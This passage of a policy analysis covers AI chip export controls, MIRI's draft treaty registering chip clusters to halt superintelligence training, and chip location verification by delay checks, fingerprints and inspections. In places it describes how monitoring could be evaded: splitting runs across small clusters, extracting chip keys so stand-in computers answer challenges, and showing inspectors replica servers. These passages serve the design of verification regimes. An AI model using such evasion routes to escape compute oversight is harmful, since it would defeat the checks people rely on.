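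McGuire also objects to the precedent. If the government applied the same formula to Blackwell a year later, it could allow the sale of 2.5 million GB300s, which would raise the computing power China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 percent over what its own chips would provide. The rule doesn't commit the government to that step, but the argument for allowing H200 sales would apply to every later generation, each much more powerful than the last.

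Few of those H200s seem to have reached China. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that NVIDIA received licenses for limited quantities but expected no meaningful shipments in the near term. Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents in January that the chip was not permitted, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. The critics' forecasts of volume therefore remain untested. Their other complaint, that the conditions are nearly impossible to enforce, is more relevant to a treaty. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that a buyer can redirect chips after import or hide behind a shell company, and that American officials have little power to check. Inspectors with a right of access would be better able to check, so a treaty could give older chips lighter treatment where an export rule could not. But if the treaty dropped those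 chips from the declarations altogether, inspectors would lose the list they need for any later check.

### From single chips to total capacity

A performance limit on individual chips does not account for what a buyer can do with many of them, and BIS has gradually added limits on totals. The supercomputer rule was an early example, and the AI Diffusion Rule added another in January 2025. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives that limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for certain individual buyers, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has since formally withdrawn most of it.

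The newest limit concerns chips that a company uses but does not own. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit treats linked data centers as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can also apply when someone transfers chips after the original sale or changes their use. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

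The table shows whether each of the main chips is over each line. "Over" means over the line for a license in the 2022 and 2023 columns, and over the line for case-by-case review in the January 2026 column.

| Chip | TPP | 2022 line | 2023 line | January 2026 line | Chips that make up 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Over | Over | Under | 2,400 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Under (slow links) | Over | Under | 2,400 |
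| H100, H200 | 15,832 | Over | Over | Under | 760 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Under (slow links) | Over | Under | 760 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Under | Under | Under | Apparently not counted |
| B200 | 36,000 | Over | Over | Over | 330 |

The last column shows that a data center at the limit could complete 10^24 FLOP in about a month, whether it uses A100s, H100s or B200s. Counting totals therefore treats the three generations alike, and nobody has to decide when the A100 has become too old to matter. The H20 is an exception because the November rule counts only chips in the export categories that Morrison Foerster lists, and IFP places the H20 in a different one. A limit on totals can thus miss some chips if it relies on chip-by-chip rules to decide which ones count.

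The obvious way around such a limit is to split the work among several clusters. Tang and Tran report that several experts in their working group concluded that, if a job were divided among about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of the run it is meant to catch. Counting linked data centers together helps only if officials can discover the links, which is difficult when a customer rents through several companies. A tenth of the November limit is 1.2 million TPP, equal to about 240 A100s or 33 B200s. At that level, inspectors would have to examine many university and business clusters that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

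## MIRI's draft agreement: count capacity and begin with the largest clusters

MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and have since revised, is the fullest proposal that ranks chips by something other than generation. Like the newest American export rule, which covers remote access, it counts the total capacity of a group of chips. It applies above 253,184 TPP, about a forty-seventh of the export rule's threshold of 12 million.

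The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. A new Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of chips and coordinate inspections.

### What the draft covers

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for smaller runs above 10^22. A developer would have to report the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Anyone can download some of those models, so the limit is meant to prevent large changes to them rather than their use.

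To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are, so the draft would let owners run a covered chip cluster only in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are.

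The definition lists a few products as examples but applies the same limit to chips of every launch date and product family. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers because they are faster. In 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster can have at most 50 A100s, 7 B200s or 3 Rubins without exceeding it. A single eight-chip B200 server is therefore a covered cluster, while it would take seven eight-chip A100 servers to make one. The draft also allows inspectors to measure capacity in TPP, and by that measure two Rubins are enough to exceed the limit.

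### The register and its order

Each country would have 120 days to give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its covered clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. The country would update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and wait for approval before making the transfer. Because the register lists chip types, inspectors could sort it by generation, though the draft doesn't require them to.

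An appendix calls for finding the largest clusters first. The table gives the deadline for clusters above each size and the time a cluster of exactly that size needs to reach the two main training limits. These training times come from the draft and assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization. The last two columns show how many A100s or B200s match each size in 16-bit speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | In A100s | In B200s |
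|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 31,700 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3,170 | 440 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 317 | 44 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 51 | 7 |

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters mainly because these can reach the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find, since they need big buildings, a lot of electricity and many workers. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For clusters of 100 or fewer, the authorities would depend more on mandatory reporting and on offers to buy the chips or house them in a monitored facility.

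The deadlines follow the training times closely. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that began a forbidden run on the day the agreement took effect would need 12 days, and its deadline is day 10. Clusters of 100 and 16 H100s also reach their deadlines shortly before they could finish such a run. Clusters in the middle of a band could finish before their deadline, since 5,000 H100s need only 2.3 days and also have until day 10. The draft addresses this by calling for governments to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement starts.

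A100 clusters would be slower than the table suggests. They cannot train in 8-bit floating point, so a group of A100s that matches 1,000 H100s in 16-bit speed needs 23 days for the forbidden run, not 12. The order therefore places A100 clusters somewhat higher than their danger warrants.

The draft gives inconsistent deadlines for registering the smallest clusters. Its main text gives countries 120 days to register everything, while the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Negotiators would have to choose one deadline, and their choice would matter most for the types of chips that tend to be in small clusters.

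### How much the early stages would reach

Scher and colleagues expect the early stages to register most of the world's chips but only a minority of its clusters. Their estimate assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which large clusters are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule:

number of clusters larger than x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^a

If a is 1, clusters ten times as large are a tenth as common, so every tenfold range of sizes holds the same total capacity. A smaller a puts more of the capacity in the largest clusters. The next table shows the size of this effect, assuming that clusters range from 16 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly the size of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

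| Value of a | Capacity above 10,000 (day 1) | Above 1,000 (day 10) | Above 100 (day 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 56% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 12% | 39% |

Ownership figures suggest that the true value of a is low. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Such companies usually install thousands of chips in one place. If all their capacity is in clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, a is about 0.85 or less, and inspectors would have registered more than 70 percent of the world's capacity by day 10.

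The evidence on smaller clusters is much weaker. Scher and colleagues fitted their curve to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the capacity of all such systems. The dataset excludes any system that had less than 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it started up. By March 2025, that minimum was 2,000 H100-equivalents. The curve below about 1,000 is therefore largely an extrapolation from bigger clusters. Companies also have little reason to publicize small ones.

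Even a small remainder would be a lot of chips. If clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents held 1 percent of the projected world stock at the end of 2026, they would contain 520,000 H100-equivalents. At an average of 40 per cluster, inspectors would have to find 13,000 clusters.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, because the draft agreement sets a fixed limit on training. They therefore disagree with people who would skip this work because new chips will soon outnumber the existing ones.

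### Whether older chips are in smaller clusters

Ranking by cluster size would put older chips later if they tend to be in smaller clusters. Clusters of older chips count as smaller partly because each chip has less capacity. A cluster of 3,000 B200s counts as 6,800 H100-equivalents and has a deadline of day 10, while a cluster of 3,000 A100s counts as 950 H100-equivalents and has a deadline of day 100.

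Older clusters also started out with fewer chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, or about tenfold in five years. Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 V100s, had the most chips of any leading system at the start of 2019. Colossus has over 50 times its performance, so Summit was equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s and would not have made the day 1 list. (Conversions this far back are rough: Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents make less sense for systems built before about 2021.)

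There is only indirect evidence of how large A100 clusters are. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of cluster sizes by chip generation, though data from Pilz and colleagues would allow one for large systems. They found 235,000 A100s in documented systems, out of an estimated 1.5 to 3 million ever made, and 830,000 H100s and H200s, out of an estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million. An A100 was therefore roughly half as likely to be in a large, publicly known system. This could mean that a larger share of A100s is in small clusters, but it could also reflect less publicity or a poor estimate of production.

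Ownership data weakly support the same conclusion. The five big companies' share of computing power rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. If nobody resold any chips, the five own about 72 percent of the capacity added over that period. Other owners therefore have 37 percent of the older capacity and 28 percent of the newer. The difference is modest, and a company outside the top five can still have a large data center.

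Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations of the A100 in research papers, compared with 9,823 of the H100 and H200 and 902 of Blackwell chips, although the A100 is by far the rarest of these in Epoch AI's sales figures. Universities write many such papers and often own small clusters, so many of the A100s cited may be in small clusters. But researchers also rent chips in large data centers, so the count is better evidence of who uses A100s than of where they are.

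Some A100s are in large clusters. In 2020 Amazon advertised clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, or about 1,260 H100-equivalents, which would have a deadline of day 10. IFP found that Hoppers still filled most of the largest data centers in late 2025, so chips a generation behind can be in the clusters the agreement would start with. Still, A100s are probably in smaller clusters than newer chips, but no one has measured the difference.

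For the example country, the arrangement of the A100s would matter more than their age. Its 10,000 B200s, if they are all in one data center, have a capacity of 22,800 H100-equivalents and would go on the register on day 1. The 60,000 A100s are equivalent to 18,900 H100s:

- In a single data center, they would also go on the register on day 1.
- In 20 data centers of 3,000 each, they would have until day 100, though each site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 25 days.
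- In 600 sites of 100 each, they would have up to two years. At 100 visits a year, inspectors would need six years to see every site once.

Ranking by cluster size distinguishes the three cases, which a rule based on chip generation would treat alike. It also makes good use of inspectors' time, since one trip to a large site can cover thousands of chips. But inspectors must know how the chips are grouped before they can rank them, and for small clusters they often wouldn't know this.

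The ranking would also matter less over time. Under the draft, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them into larger monitored facilities. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Old chips from many small sites could end up in the same building as new ones.

At that point the Coalition Technical Body would no longer rank facilities by size alone, but would adjust its methods to how likely each facility is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues suggest that large data centers with a history of frontier training might need the most monitoring. In late 2026 these would include many Hopper sites as well as Blackwell ones.

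### Broken and retired chips

Under the draft, a broken, surplus or retired chip would count as a working one until the Coalition Technical Body had certified its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision or sell the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

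The rule saves inspectors from testing whether a chip no longer works. It also keeps a cluster on the register as its chips fail. Sixty A100s are 19 H100-equivalents, and if 12 fail, the remaining 48 are below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The cluster would still count as 60 chips until someone certified the destruction of the broken ones.

However, the register would overstate the capacity of old chips by counting ones that have failed. If chips last only three years on average, more than 600,000 of the Ampere chips sold in 2022 would have failed by the end of 2026. An inspectorate that divided its visits by registered capacity would then send too many people to count failed A100s. It could correct for this by quickly certifying the destruction of failed chips, which would be a substantial part of its work on any old generation. Hopper failures would peak around 2029, at more than a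 million a year, if those chips last five years on average.

Chips that owners threw away before the agreement are harder to account for. They have no destruction certificates, but they still appear in the sales records that the authorities would use to check the register. For the A100, inspectors would find a large gap between chips sold and chips present, and they could not easily tell how much of it is ordinary scrap. A B200 sold in 2025 is much less likely to be missing for an innocent reason.

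New chips would be easier to account for, because under the draft inspectors would follow them from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. The agreement's governing council could also cap yearly production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. Older generations would then keep their share of capacity for longer.

### The memory limit added in April 2026

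The original definition of a covered cluster counted only speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an additional limit, intended to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small clusters. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

The new memory limit affects some chip generations far more than others, though MIRI did not present it as a change in how the agreement treats old chips. The speed limit allows at most fifty A100s, which together have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times the new limit. The table shows the largest number of each chip that can stay outside monitored facilities, calculated from 16-bit speeds and the manufacturer's memory figures.

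| Chip | Speed limit alone | Memory limit alone | Both limits | Capacity allowed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 | 16 | 5.0 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16.0 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 15.9 |
| B300 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9.1 |
| Rubin | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12.1 |

The amendment does not change the allowance for the H100, B200 or Rubin. It cuts the allowance by almost half for the H200 and B300, and by two-thirds for the A100. The A100, the oldest chip in the table, now has the lowest allowance measured by computing power. Sixteen A100s would need 46 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly 13 years to reach 10^24, compared with a week and two years for 16 H100s.

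One argument for that strictness is that older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, because speed has grown faster than memory from one generation to the next. Memory determines how large a model a small cluster can hold. In the example country, the A100s have 4.8 million gigabytes and the B200s 1.8 million. An inspectorate that divided 100 visits by memory would assign 73 to the A100s, compared with 45 if it divided them by arithmetic speed. But Scher and colleagues say that memory matters less for training than speed does, which suggests using memory as they do, as a second limit rather than the main measure.

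The memory limit also closes the gap that the H20 exposed in the export rules. The draft's limit on speed alone would allow 106 H20s. The H20 has more memory than the H100, so the memory limit allows fewer than 16.

The amendment adds many small, old clusters to the inspectors' list. Owners usually buy A100s in servers of eight. Before April, someone could keep six of these servers in an unmonitored building, and now the limit is two. A lab with three servers, equivalent to about eight H100s, is now a covered site. The staged order doesn't include such a lab, because the last stage still runs from 100 H100-equivalents down to 16. The exact model also matters, since NVIDIA made a 40-gigabyte A100 too, and 32 of those fit under the limit.

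### Is 16 H100-equivalents too low?

The obvious objection to the draft is that 16 H100s are harmless. Running at 8-bit precision, they would take about a thousand years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, and models trained with that much compute have not caused a catastrophe. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, 64 H100s would still take 25 years. Existing laws also set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

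MIRI replies that the cluster limit has to fit the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Sixty-four H100s could perform that much computation in six months. Sixteen, the draft's cluster limit, would take two years, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes as unprecedentedly long for a training run. The underlying disagreement is therefore about the training limit. If negotiators raised it to 10^26 FLOP, they could raise the cluster limit a hundredfold, to 1,600 H100-equivalents, and reaching the training limit on a cluster of that size would still take two years. An owner would then need more than 5,000 A100s to have a covered cluster, so the treaty would no longer cover most small collections of old chips.

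MIRI's main argument for the low training limit is uncertainty. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to build a superintelligence, and developers can test what a model can do only after training it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It adds that some current models may already be close to dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without human help.

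Progress in training methods is the other reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI says newer data suggest a faster decline. After two years at the threefold rate, two H100s or six A100s could do what 16 H100s do today. A fixed cluster limit would miss a growing amount of dangerous hardware. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. If those restrictions failed, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already mention lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents.

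The draft is weaker on enforcement. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to monitor, and partly because few private individuals own that much computing capacity. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on owners of clusters near the limit reporting themselves, but some, such as the owner of a few old A100 servers, may not know that it applies to them.

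## Tracking chips after sale: easier for new models than for old ones

MIRI's draft would rely on owners to report their smaller clusters. Inspectors would depend less on those owners if they could verify a chip's location using the chip itself. American lawmakers have proposed something similar for exported chips, to make smuggling harder. The technology suits recent chips much better than old ones.

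### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, its House sponsor, then proposed adding it to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials verify whether the chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

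The term would cover signals from the chip itself, but also periodic visits by auditors or a written statement from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different countries and buyers.

As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips by export category, listing the categories for fast data-center chips and the computers that contain them. These categories include the A100 and most of its successors but exclude the V100 and, apparently, the H20.

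A chip already abroad would come under the requirement only if someone re-exported or transferred it. An A100 running in a Malaysian data center since 2021 could therefore stay there without any mechanism until it broke down. Huizenga's text would also allow Commerce to verify the location of exported chips, apparently including those sold before the law, and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. These powers may be the most useful part of the bill for older chips, though the record is optional. The blogger Laiba Rehman argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that it should be compulsory because it could help to verify a treaty later. The record would still have a large gap for treaty verification, since the bill exempts chips inside the United States.

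As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by October. Congress is still working on the final text. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members want included in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that using the defense bill to pass chip measures is inhibiting debate.

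The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not visit many data centers while also writing rules and handling licenses, so Commerce would presumably depend on companies' statements and on signals.

### How a delay check works

The leading remote method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

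1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could predict.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Proving identity in this way is called attestation.
3. The server checks the signature and records the time that the exchange took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

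The last step uses the fact that signals have a maximum speed:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. If a chip returns a valid answer to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it is within about 500 kilometers of that server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Indirect routes and network congestion add delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, so a regulator would combine estimates from several servers to narrow down the chip's location.

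A chip's owner can delay its answer to a server but cannot make the answer travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. A slow answer could still come from a nearby chip, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that a long delay alone cannot prove a chip is outside a forbidden region. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to put the burden of proof on the owner, by requiring every registered chip to answer quickly from its declared site and treating a slow or missing answer as a reason to visit.

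The check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips through shipping and storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. If someone copies the key out of a chip, another computer near the server can respond in its place.

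### Which generations could answer

A delay check works only if the chip has a secret key and firmware (built-in software) that can use the key to answer a server. NVIDIA has built location software of this kind, which customers can choose to install. The software will come first to Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than Hopper or Ampere chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

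An update could probably add location tracking to Hopper chips too. The H100 already contains a key, and a simple delay check has worked on it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favors location verification, estimates that a full system could take as little as six months, compared with two to three years for major changes to a chip's design, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

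In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it.

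Tracking may not work on the A100, because NVIDIA's software relies on confidential computing, a set of security features introduced with the next generation, Hopper. An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the company was examining options for both Hopper and the A100's generation, Ampere, but nobody seems to have demonstrated a key-based check on an A100.

Inspectors might instead recognize an old chip by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences that distinguish it from other chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a method that combines a fingerprint with network timing. In tests, the method placed a V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site and a B200 within 44 kilometers. The V100's result was less precise because fewer landmark servers were nearby, not because the chip was older. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*,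 Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Someone would also have to record each fingerprint from a chip they are certain is genuine, which for old chips probably means a visit.

| Chip | In the bill's categories | Remote check so far | How inspectors could confirm location soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | No | Experimental, by fingerprint | Visit |
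| A100 | Yes | No public demonstration | Visit |
| H100, H200 | Yes | Prototype on the H100 | Signal after an update, or visit |
| B200, B300 | Yes | NVIDIA's optional software | Signal if the owner installs the software, or visit |

Hopper and Blackwell make up about 90 percent of the NVIDIA chips in Epoch AI's sales figures for 2022 to 2025, so signals could in principle reach most NVIDIA chips. A treaty would also need Google, Amazon and Huawei to provide something equivalent, because companies other than NVIDIA made the chips that provided about a third of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

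### Signals cost less than visits

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of five kinds of methods for verifying a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, delay checks and attempts to locate a chip from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

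A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in the simulations.

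By rough arithmetic, visits are an expensive way to track chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, the servers would cost less than $1.50 a year for each of the 9.3 million Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. CBO estimates that a BIS employee costs about $240,000 a year. If an inspector makes 20 visits a year, each visit costs $12,000 before travel, or $4 per chip at a site with 3,000 chips and $120 per chip at a site with 100. Visits are therefore least efficient at small sites, where many of the A100s probably are.

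CSET's finding can guide a treaty only for chips that can respond to a remote check. If an A100 has no usable key, inspectors have to visit it or use some other method that needs no key. Counting diverted chips per dollar also gives an A100 the same weight as a much faster B200.

Mail-in inspections matter more for old chips than for new ones, but researchers disagree about how well they work. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective and propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country, and the method works on chips of any age. CSET's team judged mail-in inspections not secure enough, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica. An attestation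 key would help expose such fakes, but the A100 may not have a suitable one. Fingerprints could eventually make the method much more useful for old chips.

### Stronger hardware would arrive late for old chips

The keys in existing chips may be secure enough to catch smugglers but too weak to stop a government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that chips with much better security were at least two years away. Two years have passed, and NVIDIA's location software still uses the security features of existing chips. Once better chips went on sale, it would take more than another year for them to make up most of the world's stock.

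Inspectors could improve existing chips sooner by adding a small secure processor beside each one and sealing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that such a device could measure its own position and report only that it is in a permitted area, which might make it more acceptable to a government that wants to keep exact locations secret.

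If work began at the end of 2026, the retrofit would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. Under Epoch AI's assumption that chips last five years on average, only 5 to 16 percent of the A100s sold in mid-2022 would still work by then, compared with 37 to 63 percent of the H100s sold in mid-2024. Retrofitting Hopper chips such as the H100 might therefore be worthwhile, but most A100s would fail before they could be retrofitted.

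But chips may last longer than that. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. If that rate stayed constant, more than 95 percent would last ten years. Failures may become more common as chips age, but the study is some evidence that A100s will last long enough to justify a retrofit.

Inspectors would have to find each chip and gain access to it before they could retrofit it, so retrofits can make tracking easier only for chips they already know about. The Chip Security Act would not help much with retrofits, since it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

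### A registry with random samples

Scher and Thiergart's alternative needs no new technology. As in MIRI's draft, each country keeps a registry of its chips. Inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If an owner could move chips away and back between visits, the inspectorate would add cameras and controls at the exits. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry itself as highly feasible within a year, given the political will.

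Tracking works equally well for every generation of chips once they are on the inspectors' list, but older chips are harder to list. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

Inspectors have to choose the sample at random and visit at short notice. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can prepare. Preparation can be elaborate. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the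 real ones had gone to China.

A sticker is weak evidence of a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having the powered-on chip attest to its identity. Inspectors could do this with an H100 or B200. With an A100, they might have to run a known calculation and time it, which would take longer and would show that the chip is genuine hardware but not which A100 it is.

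### Dividing the work between signals and inspectors

For confirming where chips are, it is mostly right to rely on signals for the new chips and leave inspectors free to visit the old ones. Signals are cheap and can be extended to Hopper and Blackwell chips within a year or so, and an inspector who spends a day counting B200s that signals could locate is wasting time.

But a chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, presents this limitation as a privacy protection, because delay checks would not reveal what models the chips are training. Location may be enough to enforce an export rule, because the offense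 is moving the chip. A treaty on training would also have to catch forbidden runs in declared data centers, where a thousand B200s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten days while passing every location check.

Inspectors would therefore still need to visit the newest sites to check how owners use the chips. In the example country, dividing 100 visits a year in proportion to capacity gives 55 to the B200s and 45 to the A100s. Suppose inspectors spend half their time at each site confirming that the chips are there and half checking their use. Delay checks would then free about 27 of the B200s' 55 visits. If the A100s are in 600 sites of 100 chips each, adding those 27 visits to their original 45 would cut the time needed to see every site once from 13 years to 8. Moving the old chips into fewer buildings would help far more.

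Inspectors would spend some of the time saved investigating chips that don't respond. If 1% of the 10,000 B200s are offline in a given month because of faults or maintenance, inspectors would have 100 chips to account for. They could dismiss that many as normal, but 100 B200s could complete the same forbidden run in 103 days.

The threat from governments is a stronger reason to keep visiting new chips. Export officials mainly want to make smuggling more expensive, so a check that some smugglers can beat is still useful to them. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on getting around a treaty and would have physical possession of the chips. They think existing chips are probably not secure against such an opponent. A state that extracted the keys from just 340 B200s could move the chips elsewhere, leave small computers behind to answer the challenges, and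 use the chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors had stopped visiting B200 sites because the signals looked normal, nobody would notice that the chips were gone.

A treaty body would also have to run the landmark servers itself, or have both sides run them. NVIDIA's software uses the company's own servers, and Reuters reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its chips.

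The most defensible division of effort is for inspectors to use signals to routinely locate Hopper and Blackwell chips, and to make surprise visits to a random sample of them. Inspectors would spend the rest of their time checking how owners use the newest chips and whether the oldest ones are still at their registered locations. Signals would not help with an A100 that was never registered.

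## Smuggled and untraced chips: where the older stock is hardest to count

A treaty's register would start with each country's declaration of the chips it already holds, which inspectors would check against sales records, customs data and any other evidence they could find. The trade in banned chips to China shows how hard this is for outsiders. American investigators and journalists have looked into it for years, yet the upper end of the most detailed estimate is still more than five times the lower end.

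### How many chips reached China

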